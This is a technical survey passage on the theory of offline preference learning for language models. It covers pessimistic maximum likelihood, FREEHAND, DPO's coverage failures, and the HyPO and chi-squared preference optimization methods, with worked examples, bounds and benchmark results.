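The simplest way to learn from a fixed set of comparisons is to fit a reward by maximum likelihood and then choose the policy that scores highest under it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which this greedy policy falls short of the optimal one by at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons $n > 1$, even though the data cover the optimal policy well.

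### One misleading label

The problem has one prompt, four responses and a linear reward. Two features matter, and their true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | one with $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

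The best response, $a_4$, never appears in the data. But the many comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ determine the second weight, which is also the advantage of $a_4$ over $a_3$. The linear coverage coefficient of $a_4$ relative to $a_3$ is therefore close to 1.

Only one comparison, between $a_2$ and $a_3$, carries information about the first weight. Judges prefer $a_2$ 27% of the time, even though it is worse. When they do, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, and the two worst responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, get the highest fitted rewards. The greedy policy then picks one of them and loses at least 1.0, so the expected loss is at least 0.26. The error comes from $a_3$, which the judges saw only once.

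The published proof assumes $n > 500$, although the theorem is stated for every $n$ above 1. The theorem does hold for small $n$, except when nearly every label favours $a_1$ over $a_2$, so that the limit on the size of the weights pushes the first weight below zero. The probability of this is never much above 2%.

The data distribution in this example changes with $n$, because the data contain only one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ however large $n$ is. If those comparisons made up a fixed share of the data, the greedy policy would eventually choose $a_4$. The example rules out a guarantee for greedy policies in which the required sample size depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy.

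The danger grows with the number of rare responses, and a language model has far more than ten. Even if only ten bad responses each appear once, against a response that is better by 1, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%. Fitting an unrestricted reward class then gives the winner the highest reward the class allows.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues fix this by scoring each policy under the least favourable weights that are still plausible. Their bound on the fitted parameter says that, with high probability, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ with radius $f = C\kappa\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ in the norm $\|\cdot\|_\Sigma$. Let $v_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi] - \phi_0$ be a policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector $\phi_0$. If we ignore the separate limit on the length of $\theta$, the minimum over the ellipsoid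 has a closed form:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \langle \hat\theta, v_\pi\rangle - f\,\|v_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The algorithm returns the policy with the highest $\hat J$. The penalty is the radius times the linear coverage coefficient, so it is large for policies that the data cover poorly. The penalty depends on the average feature vector over all prompts, so it is milder than penalizing each response separately.

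In the four-response problem, with $\phi_0$ set to the features of $a_3$, the penalty on $a_4$ is about $f$ and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The penalty on $a_2$ is $f\sqrt{n}$, which doesn't shrink and exceeds any weight the class allows when $C \geq 1$. The algorithm therefore never picks $a_1$ or $a_2$. It may pick $a_3$ at first, losing 0.1 in reward, until the data are good enough to show that $a_4$ is better.

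Pessimism guarantees a suboptimality of at most $2f\,\|v_{\pi^\star}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on all problems whose coverage coefficient is at most $\Lambda$. Pessimism therefore achieves the best possible dependence on the dimension, the coverage and the number of comparisons.

### FREEHAND

The ellipsoid requires a linear reward. Zhan and colleagues replace it with a set defined by the likelihood itself, which makes sense for any reward class. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, has three steps:

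1. Find the reward $\hat r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ with the highest log-likelihood $\ell_n$.
2. Keep every reward whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the maximum: $\mathcal{R}_n = \{r \in \mathcal{R} : \ell_n(r) \ge \ell_n(\hat r) - \zeta\}$. The slack is a constant times $\log(\mathcal{N}(1/n)/\delta)$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the bracketing number.
3. Return the policy with the best worst-case score,

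$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_n} S_r(\pi), \qquad S_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r],$$

where $\mu$ is a reference distribution of responses, usually that of the second response in each pair.

Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$ matters because labels determine only reward differences. Suppose there are two responses, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the data contain only the first response. Without the subtraction, both responses have a worst-case reward of 0, because for each one some plausible reward function assigns it 0. The algorithm then has no basis for preferring the response in the data. With the first response as the reference, the first has a worst-case score of 0 and the second has −1, so the algorithm chooses the first.

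The reference vector $\phi_0$ serves the same purpose in the linear algorithm. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The data contain no information about the weight on the first feature, because that feature cancels from every comparison. With $\phi_0 = 0$, the coverage coefficient of the first response grows without limit as the regularization of $\Sigma$ goes to zero, but with $\phi_0 = (1, 0)$ it is at most 1. They recommend setting $\phi_0$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

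The subtraction also ensures that the learned policy's responses are no worse on average than those in the data. The policy that draws its responses from $\mu$ scores zero under every reward function, so the best worst-case score is at least zero. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}_n$, this gives $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\mu)$. The inequality has no error term, so it holds even with very few labels. However, it requires the exact value of $\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$, and estimating that from the data adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$.

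### The theorem and its proof

FREEHAND's guarantee is the offline bound from the first section, with the bracketing number in place of the class size. Under the same assumptions, and if the effects of actions are known, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for any comparator policy,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{c\; C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})^2\; \kappa^2\; \log(\mathcal{N}(1/n)/\delta)}{n}}.$$

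Here $C_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the coverage coefficient restricted to errors the reward class can make. The algorithm doesn't take the comparator as input, so the policy it learns in one run competes with every policy that the data cover well.

The proof uses the likelihood bound twice. First, the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}_n$ with high probability. Assume that it is, and let $r'$ be the reward in $\mathcal{R}_n$ that is worst for the comparator. Then

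$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - J(\hat\pi) &= S_{r^\star}(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - S_{r^\star}(\hat\pi) \\
&\le S_{r^\star}(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_n} S_r(\hat\pi) \\
&\le S_{r^\star}(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_n} S_r(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) \\
&= S_{r^\star}(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - S_{r'}(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}).
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because the minimum is no larger than the value at $r^\star$, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest minimum. The last line depends only on the comparator and, by the definition of $C_{\mathcal{R}}$, is at most $C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})$ times the root-mean-square error of $r'$ on the data. The second use of the likelihood bound limits that error to order $\kappa\sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}(1/n)/\delta)/n}$ for every reward in $\mathcal{R}_n$.

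Zhan and colleagues do not specify the constant $c$. For a finite class, the calculation in the section on maximum likelihood gives $c = 3$, with the logarithmic term equal to $\log(2|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)$.

### The running example at two sample sizes

This example reuses responses A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0 and reference probabilities 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49. The reference policy generates all the pairs and also serves as $\mu$. The slack is 10, which is about what the theory requires for a thousand candidate rewards at δ = 0.05, and the labels are assumed to come out in exactly their expected proportions. The table is computed as if the reward class contained every reward function with a range of at most 2.

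| | 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of A with B or C | 20 | 198 |
| Lowest plausible value of A − B | −1.25 | 0.23 |
| Worst-case score of "always A" | −0.74 | 0.72 |
| Worst-case score of "always B" | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Policy that FREEHAND returns | 94% B, 6% A | always A |
| Its true expected reward | 1.06 | 2.00 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the data can't rule out that A is worse than both other responses, so FREEHAND mostly answers B. It occasionally answers A to hedge against reward functions in which B is barely better than C. It switches to always answering A at about 5,700 comparisons, when every plausible reward function ranks A above B.

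A greedy algorithm would do better here, because the fit ranks A first from the start. Even with realistic label noise, the greedy algorithm would choose A in more than nine out of ten datasets of 1,000 comparisons. Pessimism lowers the reward by about one unit because the rare response happens to be the best one. It helps when rare responses are numerous and mostly bad, but a developer can't tell from the fitted reward alone which case applies.

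The theorem guarantees much less than FREEHAND achieves. With $c = 3$, its bound on the gap to "always A" is 12 at the smaller sample size and 3.8 at the larger, both above the largest possible gap of 2. For "always B" the bounds are 1.2 and 0.38, but FREEHAND does at least as well as "always B" at both sample sizes. The bound for "always A" doesn't fall to 1 until about 143,000 comparisons, 25 times as many as it takes for FREEHAND to choose that policy.

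### Unknown transitions and comparisons of single actions

When the effects of actions are unknown, the algorithm has to learn them from the recorded trajectories. Zhan and colleagues treat the transition probabilities in the same way as the reward. The algorithm fits them by maximum likelihood, keeps every model within a slack of the best one, and chooses the policy that does best under the worst combination of reward and transitions. With a horizon of $H$ steps, this adds a second term to the bound:

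$$H R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{c\; C_P^2\; \log(H \mathcal{N}_P(1/n)/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$\mathcal{N}_P$ is the largest bracketing number among the transition classes, and $C_P$ measures how well the data cover the individual steps the comparator takes. Per-step coverage is enough for this term because the trajectories record every transition.

When judges compare single actions in the same state, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues fits the advantage function, which gives the loss from taking an action instead of the optimal one, and always picks the action with the highest fitted value. It can do this safely without pessimism because their coverage condition includes every action in the states that the optimal policy visits, so a fit that badly overrated an action there would conflict with the data.

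Their proof also needs a *margin condition*. If each state has a single optimal action, the learned policy follows the optimal path until its first wrong choice, so its loss is at most the reward range times the probability of a wrong choice somewhere on that path. A wrong choice requires an estimation error at least as large as the gap between the chosen action and the optimal one, so the condition limits how often this gap is small. For some $t_0 > 0$ and $\nu > 0$ and for every $t > 0$, the optimal policy must have probability at most $(t/t_0)^\nu$ of reaching a state where a given action is worse than the optimal one by a positive amount less than $t$.

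The error then falls like $n^{-\nu/(\nu+2)}$. This rate is $n^{-1/3}$ for $\nu = 1$ and the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $\nu = 2$. If the gap never falls below some fixed size, $\nu$ is infinite and the error falls like $1/n$, so halving it takes twice as many labels. The bound also contains a factor for the number of possible actions, so it is unsuitable when each action is a whole text response.

Action comparisons also reduce the link factor κ, which depends on the largest advantage instead of the largest total reward. If a task has ten steps worth up to 1 each, but no single mistake lowers the total reward by more than 1, κ falls from about 22,000 to 5. However, the theorem assumes that judges predict without systematic error how the optimal policy would continue.

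### Solving the max-min problem

FREEHAND's third step is computationally hard in general. Each candidate policy has its own least favourable reward, and finding that reward requires solving a constrained optimization over all the comparisons. The linear case has the closed form above, but for neural networks there is no guarantee of solving either the inner problem of finding the reward or the outer problem of choosing the policy.

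Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty, using a Lagrange multiplier α:

$$\max_\pi \min_r\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] - \alpha\,\ell_n(r).$$

A developer can alternate gradient steps on the two networks. The policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning on the current reward. The reward step draws a response from the current policy, a response from $\mu$ and a labelled comparison. It lowers the reward of the first response, raises the reward of the second, and adjusts the reward to fit the label. If the policy drifts towards responses that the comparisons give little information about, fitting the labels doesn't offset the lowering, so the rewards of those responses fall.

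Because the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic near its maximum, the constrained problem penalizes poor coverage in proportion to the coverage coefficient, while the Lagrangian version with a fixed multiplier penalizes it in proportion to the coefficient's square. For an unrestricted reward class, that square roughly equals the policy's divergence from the reference policy as measured by chi-squared, which is also used as a regularizer in direct alignment.

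The theorem doesn't cover the result of these gradient steps, because alternating updates may not converge to the max-min solution. As evidence that the approach is workable, Zhan and colleagues cite a similar relaxation that performed well on standard benchmarks in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where rewards are observed. Zhu and colleagues point to a substitute that takes less computation, the KL penalty that keeps InstructGPT's policy close to the original model. But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage, so this penalty can't simply replace the confidence set in the proof.

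### Choosing which comparisons to label

Some projects have many recorded trajectories but no labels yet. A hospital, for example, may have treatment records and clinicians willing to compare some of them, but be unable to experiment on patients. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) ask which pairs to show the judges in this situation.

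Their algorithm first fits a model of the transitions to the recorded trajectories. It then repeatedly picks a pair, obtains a label and refits the reward, and at the end it returns a policy that is pessimistic about both reward and transitions. The simplest rule takes pairs from the records, either at random or by choosing the pair whose label the plausible reward functions disagree about most. For both versions they prove a bound of the form

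$$\frac{\text{transition factor}}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{\text{reward factor}}{\sqrt{N_p}},$$

up to logarithms, where $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions and $N_p$ the number of labels. More labels reduce only the second term, so a label budget is worth extending only until the two terms are of similar size. Choosing the most disputed pair multiplies the second term by a factor of at most 1, and the theorem doesn't establish that the factor is ever much smaller.

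Pace and colleagues propose a different rule, Sim-OPRL, in which judges compare trajectories simulated with the fitted model. It chooses comparisons optimistically, because those between potentially optimal policies are the most useful, but it is pessimistic about states that the records barely contain, because the simulation is unreliable there. In several environments, they report better results than with pairs from the records. The developer of a language model can generate any response and have it judged, so the simulation would be exact and the problem would become online learning.

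### Algorithmic stability as an alternative

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, obtain an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, without pessimism, where $n$ is the number of training prompts. They criticize earlier analyses for assuming coverage that high-dimensional data rarely provide and for treating policy training as an exact maximization. Their own analysis studies the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized reward on the training prompts.

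The reward is linear in known features, and each candidate policy $\pi_\theta$ is the regularized optimum for the reward $\langle\theta, \phi(x,a)\rangle$, with β set to 1 by rescaling the reward. The analysis uses algorithmic stability. If replacing one training prompt hardly changes the policy's performance on any prompt, then performance on the training prompts is a good estimate of performance on new ones.

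The central assumption is *feature coverage*. Let $V$ be the covariance matrix of the features under the learned policy, averaged over the training prompts. The feature vector of every response to every possible prompt must lie within distance $\epsilon_n$ of the column space of $V$, where $\epsilon_n$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

| | FREEHAND | Stability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What $n$ counts | Labelled comparisons | Prompts |
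| Reward | Estimated from labels | Known exactly |
| Reward class | Any class with a finite bracketing number | Linear in known features |
| What the data must cover | The comparator's responses | The features of all prompts and responses |
| Objective | Expected reward | KL-regularized reward |
| Policy optimization | Exact max-min solution | Exact solution or gradient ascent |

The two rates look alike but apply to different errors. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available, so their theorem doesn't cover label noise or the number of comparisons needed to learn a reward model. Their coverage condition is also uniform over prompts and responses, whereas FREEHAND requires coverage only for the policy against which its performance is measured.

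With the true reward available, feature coverage implies a faster rate for the exact solution. The gradient of the training objective is $V(\theta^\star - \theta)$, which is zero at the learned parameter $\hat\theta$, so $\theta^\star - \hat\theta$ is orthogonal to the range of $V$. The rewards implied by $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^\star$ can then differ only through the remainder, which is at most of order $\epsilon_n$ on every response. The loss in regularized reward is the KL divergence between the two policies, which is of order $\epsilon_n^2$, or at most order $1/n^2$. The proof gives a slower rate because it uses the average reward on the training prompts, which fluctuates by order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Most of the result therefore follows from the assumption that $\epsilon_n$ is at most of order $1/n$.

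The more distinctive part bounds the optimization error, which FREEHAND's theorem leaves out. After $T$ steps, gradient ascent has an error of order $T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}$, and stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt per step, has an error of order $T^{-1/8} + n^{-1/2}$. Matching the exact solution's rate takes $n^2$ and $n^4$ steps respectively. With 1,000 prompts, these are a million and a trillion steps, so the bounds are far from describing practical training.

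The stability theorem still applies when a developer trains on a fitted linear reward, with the fitted weights in place of $\theta^\star$. It guarantees that training approaches the best regularized policy for the fitted reward. In the four-response problem, after the one misleading label, that policy favours $a_1$ and $a_2$ over responses that are at least 0.9 better.

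## Learning offline by direct alignment

FREEHAND's guarantee requires the data to cover only the comparator well, but nobody knows how to solve its max-min problem reliably for a language model. DPO only minimizes an ordinary supervised loss on the comparisons. Its only protection against overrated rare responses is the KL penalty, which is too weak to give the same kind of guarantee.

### Why no value of β suits DPO

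If the policy class is rich enough, DPO returns the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective under the maximum-likelihood reward. It is therefore a greedy method, and its shortfall relative to a comparator policy has two main sources.

One source of error is overoptimization, in which the policy scores well under the fitted reward but has a low true reward. By the transfer inequality, this error can be as large as the error on the data times the square root of the learned policy's coverage coefficient. With a KL penalty, that coefficient can reach $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. The other source is bias. Even with a perfect reward, the penalty can leave the policy's true reward below the comparator's by up to β times the comparator's KL divergence from the reference policy.

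A small β reduces the bias but increases the possible overoptimization. Since the error on the data shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the bound is useful only if $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ stays below $n$, so β must be at least $R_{\max}/\log n$. The limit on the bias then shrinks only like $1/\log n$, and halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

Huang and colleagues construct an example in which DPO really is this slow. On one of its prompts, the reward class contains two candidates, which differ only on two rare responses:

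| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | the rest | 0 | 0 |

For large $n$, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare response. Both candidates then fit the labels equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one. No algorithm could identify the good rare response from such data, but a cautious algorithm could still perform as well as the policy that always gives the safe response, which has a coverage coefficient of only 2.

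With $n = 1{,}000$ and β = 0.05, DPO's policy for the wrong reward gives the rare bad response 96% of the time. At β = 0.145 it gives the safe response 94% of the time, so this prompt alone doesn't rule out DPO. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which the safe response is better than the others by only $\log 2/(2\log n)$, or 0.05 for $n = 1{,}000$. At β = 0.145, DPO gives the safe response to that prompt only 59% of the time, so it needs a smaller β there than on the first prompt. When DPO has the wrong reward, it loses at least a constant amount if β is at most $1/(2\log n)$, and at least order $1/\log n$ if β is larger.

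At small β, DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data here, because it moves the probability to a response that the data don't contain. Practitioners often observe that DPO makes both preferred and rejected responses less likely. This isn't always harmful. In the earlier example with shared features, DPO correctly moved probability towards the best response, which was missing from the data. A developer therefore can't tell from falling probabilities alone whether training is going wrong.

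### Computing the KL term on fresh samples

DPO's loss only involves responses in the dataset, so it cannot directly penalize probability that the policy puts on other responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of their coverage paper, shows how badly DPO can fail when there are responses that the reference policy never gives.

Suppose there are three responses and the reference policy only ever gives the first two. Suppose also that β = 0.1 and DPO's implicit rewards for those two are both 0.01 too low. Their probabilities are then too low by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, which leaves 9.5% for the third response. This error can't be detected from the preference labels, because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards, which is correct. Since the reference policy never gives the third response, the learned policy's KL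 divergence from it is infinite, and so is the loss in regularized reward.

Song and colleagues conclude from this construction that DPO needs global coverage, a finite worst-case density ratio for every policy. They also prove that global coverage is enough, with an error proportional to the worst ratio times the reward error on the data. The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term, since the true reward falls by at most 9.5% of its range. A language model usually gives every text a positive probability, so in practice the KL divergence would be finite, though possibly very large.

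Two-stage RLHF computes the KL term on responses sampled from the current policy. Song and colleagues call this an online method, although it collects no new labels. If the fitted rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. The guarantee then needs only local coverage, which limits the density ratio for policies within that divergence of the reference policy.

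For a language model, local coverage is often only slightly weaker than global coverage, since even a small KL divergence allows a very large density ratio. The bounded reward model gives a more useful limit by directly keeping the final policy's density ratio below $e^{2R'/\beta}$. DPO has no such limit unless the developer bounds its implicit rewards. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering only the optimal policy isn't enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

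Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds the missing term to DPO. Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled comparisons, samples fresh responses from the current policy, and uses them to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy. It then takes a gradient step on

$$\text{DPO loss} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

HyPO needs no reward model and no labels for the fresh responses, but generating them makes it slower than DPO. The theorem covers a version with a hard limit on the divergence, but in practice λ replaces that limit.

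Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. On a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO (46.4% vs. 42.2%) and a lower KL divergence (27 vs. 45). On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's win rate was 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49, compared with 69.

The gains in general chat were smaller. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to user instructions, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. HyPO's summarization win rates remained below published results for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for two-stage RLHF. Song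 and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage doesn't explain all of RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

### Replacing the logarithm in DPO

Huang and colleagues keep the training data fixed and change the regularizer. Their method is chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. Consider a penalty of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$ for a convex function $f$. For a fixed prompt, setting the derivative of the regularized reward to zero gives

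$$r^\star(x,a) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right) + \text{a constant for the prompt},$$

as long as the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability. The KL divergence has $f(z) = z\log z$ and leads to the logarithm in DPO. The chi-squared divergence has $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2$ and $f'(z) = z - 1$, so the density ratio would grow linearly with the reward.

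Chi-squared regularization alone doesn't fit the derivation because its optimum can give responses zero probability. In the running example (rewards 2, 1 and 0, and reference probabilities 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49), the identity at β = 0.2 would require a density ratio of −1.6 for response C. The optimum sets C's probability to zero instead, and the identity fails. Adding the KL divergence prevents this, because $\log z$ goes to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero. The sum of the two penalties has the derivative

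$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

The same guarantee holds for $z + \gamma\log z$ with any $\gamma \in (0, 1]$, so the log term has to be present but does not need full weight.

This link limits the density ratio. The ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so some response has a ratio of at most 1, where $\phi$ is at most 1. Rewards differ by at most $R_{\max}$, so every ratio $z$ satisfies $\phi(z) = z + \log z \le 1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. The logarithm is positive for ratios above 1, so $z \le 1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. At $R_{\max} = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 21, compared with 490 million for KL regularization alone.

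χPO puts $\phi$ where DPO has the logarithm and minimizes

$$-\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}\!\left[\beta\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(a_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_+ \mid x)}\right) - \beta\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(a_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_- \mid x)}\right)\right]\right),$$

where the clipping keeps the difference between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$. Apart from the clipping, this is a one-line change to DPO. The same β has a much stronger effect in χPO, as the optimal policies for the running example show:

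| β | Probability of A, KL only | Probability of A, χPO's penalty | Expected reward, KL only | Expected reward, χPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 1.94 |

χPO needs a much smaller β to favour A, and it can use one without letting the density ratio grow exponentially. The next table returns to the two-prompt example. It gives the loss against "always safe" when each method has the wrong reward and the best possible β for it.

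| Comparisons | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |

The example itself changes with $n$, since the rare responses become rarer and the small reward gap shrinks.

### The theorem and the choice of β

χPO's theorem assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a policy class that contains the optimum for the mixed penalty, and implicit rewards that differ by at most $V_{\max}$ between any two responses to a prompt. Let $C$ be the comparator's average density ratio, and write

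$$E = \frac{V_{\max}^2\, e^{4R_{\max}} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every comparator at once, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a universal constant,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C E} \;+\; \beta C \;+\; \frac{E}{\beta}.$$

The term $\sqrt{CE}$ is the error in the comparator's estimated reward, $\beta C$ is the bias from the penalty, and $E/\beta$ bounds overoptimization. Setting $\beta = \sqrt{E/C}$ makes all three terms equal, so the total is $3\sqrt{CE}$ and the error falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

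This choice requires knowing $C$, which a developer usually can't compute because the optimal policy is unknown. Setting $\beta = \sqrt{E}$ doesn't require $C$, but the bias becomes $C\sqrt{E}$. For $\sqrt{E} = 0.01$ and $C = 2$, the bound is 0.044, barely more than the 0.042 for the ideal β. For $C = 100$, it is 1.11 instead of 0.3, and making up the difference would take about 14 times as many labels. Not knowing $C$ therefore makes the bound much looser only for poorly covered comparators. When the policy class comes from a class of bounded rewards, a single β achieves the better rate for all comparators, but Huang and colleagues know of no way to find it from the data.

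The guarantees for χPO and FREEHAND have the same dependence on $n$, and both need coverage only of the comparator, but χPO's bound is weaker in two ways. First, it uses the full density ratio, so it does not improve when the reward class restricts the possible errors. If the reward in the running example has a single feature, the coefficient for "always A" is 100 for χPO and 4.1 for FREEHAND. Second, the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in its error is larger than FREEHAND's link factor κ. At $R_{\max} = 2$, the two factors are 55 and 9.5. χPO's advantage is that it replaces the max-min problem with a supervised loss.

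Huang and colleagues prove a similar bound for two-stage RLHF with a smoothed chi-squared penalty. This bound depends on $R_{\max}$ instead of $V_{\max}$, because a developer can clip an explicit reward model directly. Neither bound extends to preferences that no reward function can describe, because single-policy coverage is then not enough for any algorithm to succeed.

### How a supervised loss can be pessimistic

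χPO never builds a confidence set or computes a worst-case reward, so it isn't obvious where its pessimism comes from. The proof starts from the learned policy's implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. By the derivation of the link, $\hat\pi$ is exactly the policy that maximizes $\hat r$ minus the mixed penalty. This is true of every policy and its own implicit reward, even if training stops early. The role of training is to make $\hat r$ accurate on the data.

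Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the implicit reward gaps on the data, and let $D$ be the learned policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as the comparator on the penalized objective, the loss splits into a part for the comparator and a part for $\hat\pi$. The comparator's part is of order $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \beta C$. By the transfer inequality, the part for $\hat\pi$ is at most of order

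$$\sqrt{1+2D}\;\varepsilon - \beta D \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $D$. However far $\hat\pi$ moves from the reference policy, the penalty grows faster than the possible reward error, so the proof doesn't need the data to cover $\hat\pi$.

DPO's policy also maximizes its own implicit reward minus its penalty, but subtracting β times the KL divergence doesn't cancel the reward error in the same way. The policy described in the coverage section has a KL divergence of 0.4 and an average density ratio of about $10^{16}$. At β = 0.1, its KL penalty is 0.04 and its chi-squared penalty would be about $5 \times 10^{14}$, while the reward error could be $10^8$ times ε.

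The limit on the density ratio gives every candidate policy a coverage coefficient of order $1/\beta$, and an ordinary all-policy argument would then yield an error of order $n^{-1/3}$. The proof improves this to $n^{-1/2}$ by cancelling the penalty against the reward error.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Three groups, led by Liu, Cen and Fisch, proposed a different remedy in 2024, which Huang and colleagues describe and criticize. It adds a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the DPO loss:

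$$\text{DPO loss} - \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log \pi(a \mid x)], \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The extra term rewards the policy for keeping the reference policy's responses likely, and it is as easy to implement as ordinary fine-tuning. It comes from a pessimistic max-min problem, in which the policy maximizes its KL-regularized advantage over the reference policy under the least favourable reward that still fits the labels well. This problem has a single-policy guarantee for general reward classes.

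The derivation turns it into a simple loss by swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum. For a given reward, the best policy is then the KL-regularized optimum, and substituting it produces the SFT term. The swap is valid if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this condition, but linear rewards with a convex set of weights do, so DPO with the SFT term has the same guarantee in that case.

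The two-prompt example shows why convexity matters. When the data contain neither rare response, the two candidate rewards fit equally well and give the SFT term the same value. The combined loss can therefore return the policy for the wrong reward, whatever α is, and Huang and colleagues prove that it then has the same losses as DPO. A convex class would also contain the average of the two candidates, which the SFT term favours. The average gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5, the same as the safe response, so the resulting policy mostly gives the safe response because the rare ones have tiny reference probabilities.

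The counterexample shows that the guarantee doesn't hold for every non-convex class, but the class it uses contains only two rewards. A large network may be able to represent something close to their average, and the SFT term could then work much as it does in the convex case. χPO has the stronger theorem because it doesn't require the class to contain such averages. Huang and colleagues compare χPO only with plain DPO in their experiments, so their results don't show which remedy works better in practice.

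### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with one billion parameters on about 93,000 TL;DR comparisons. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with those in the fine-tuning dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives average win rates over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
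| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
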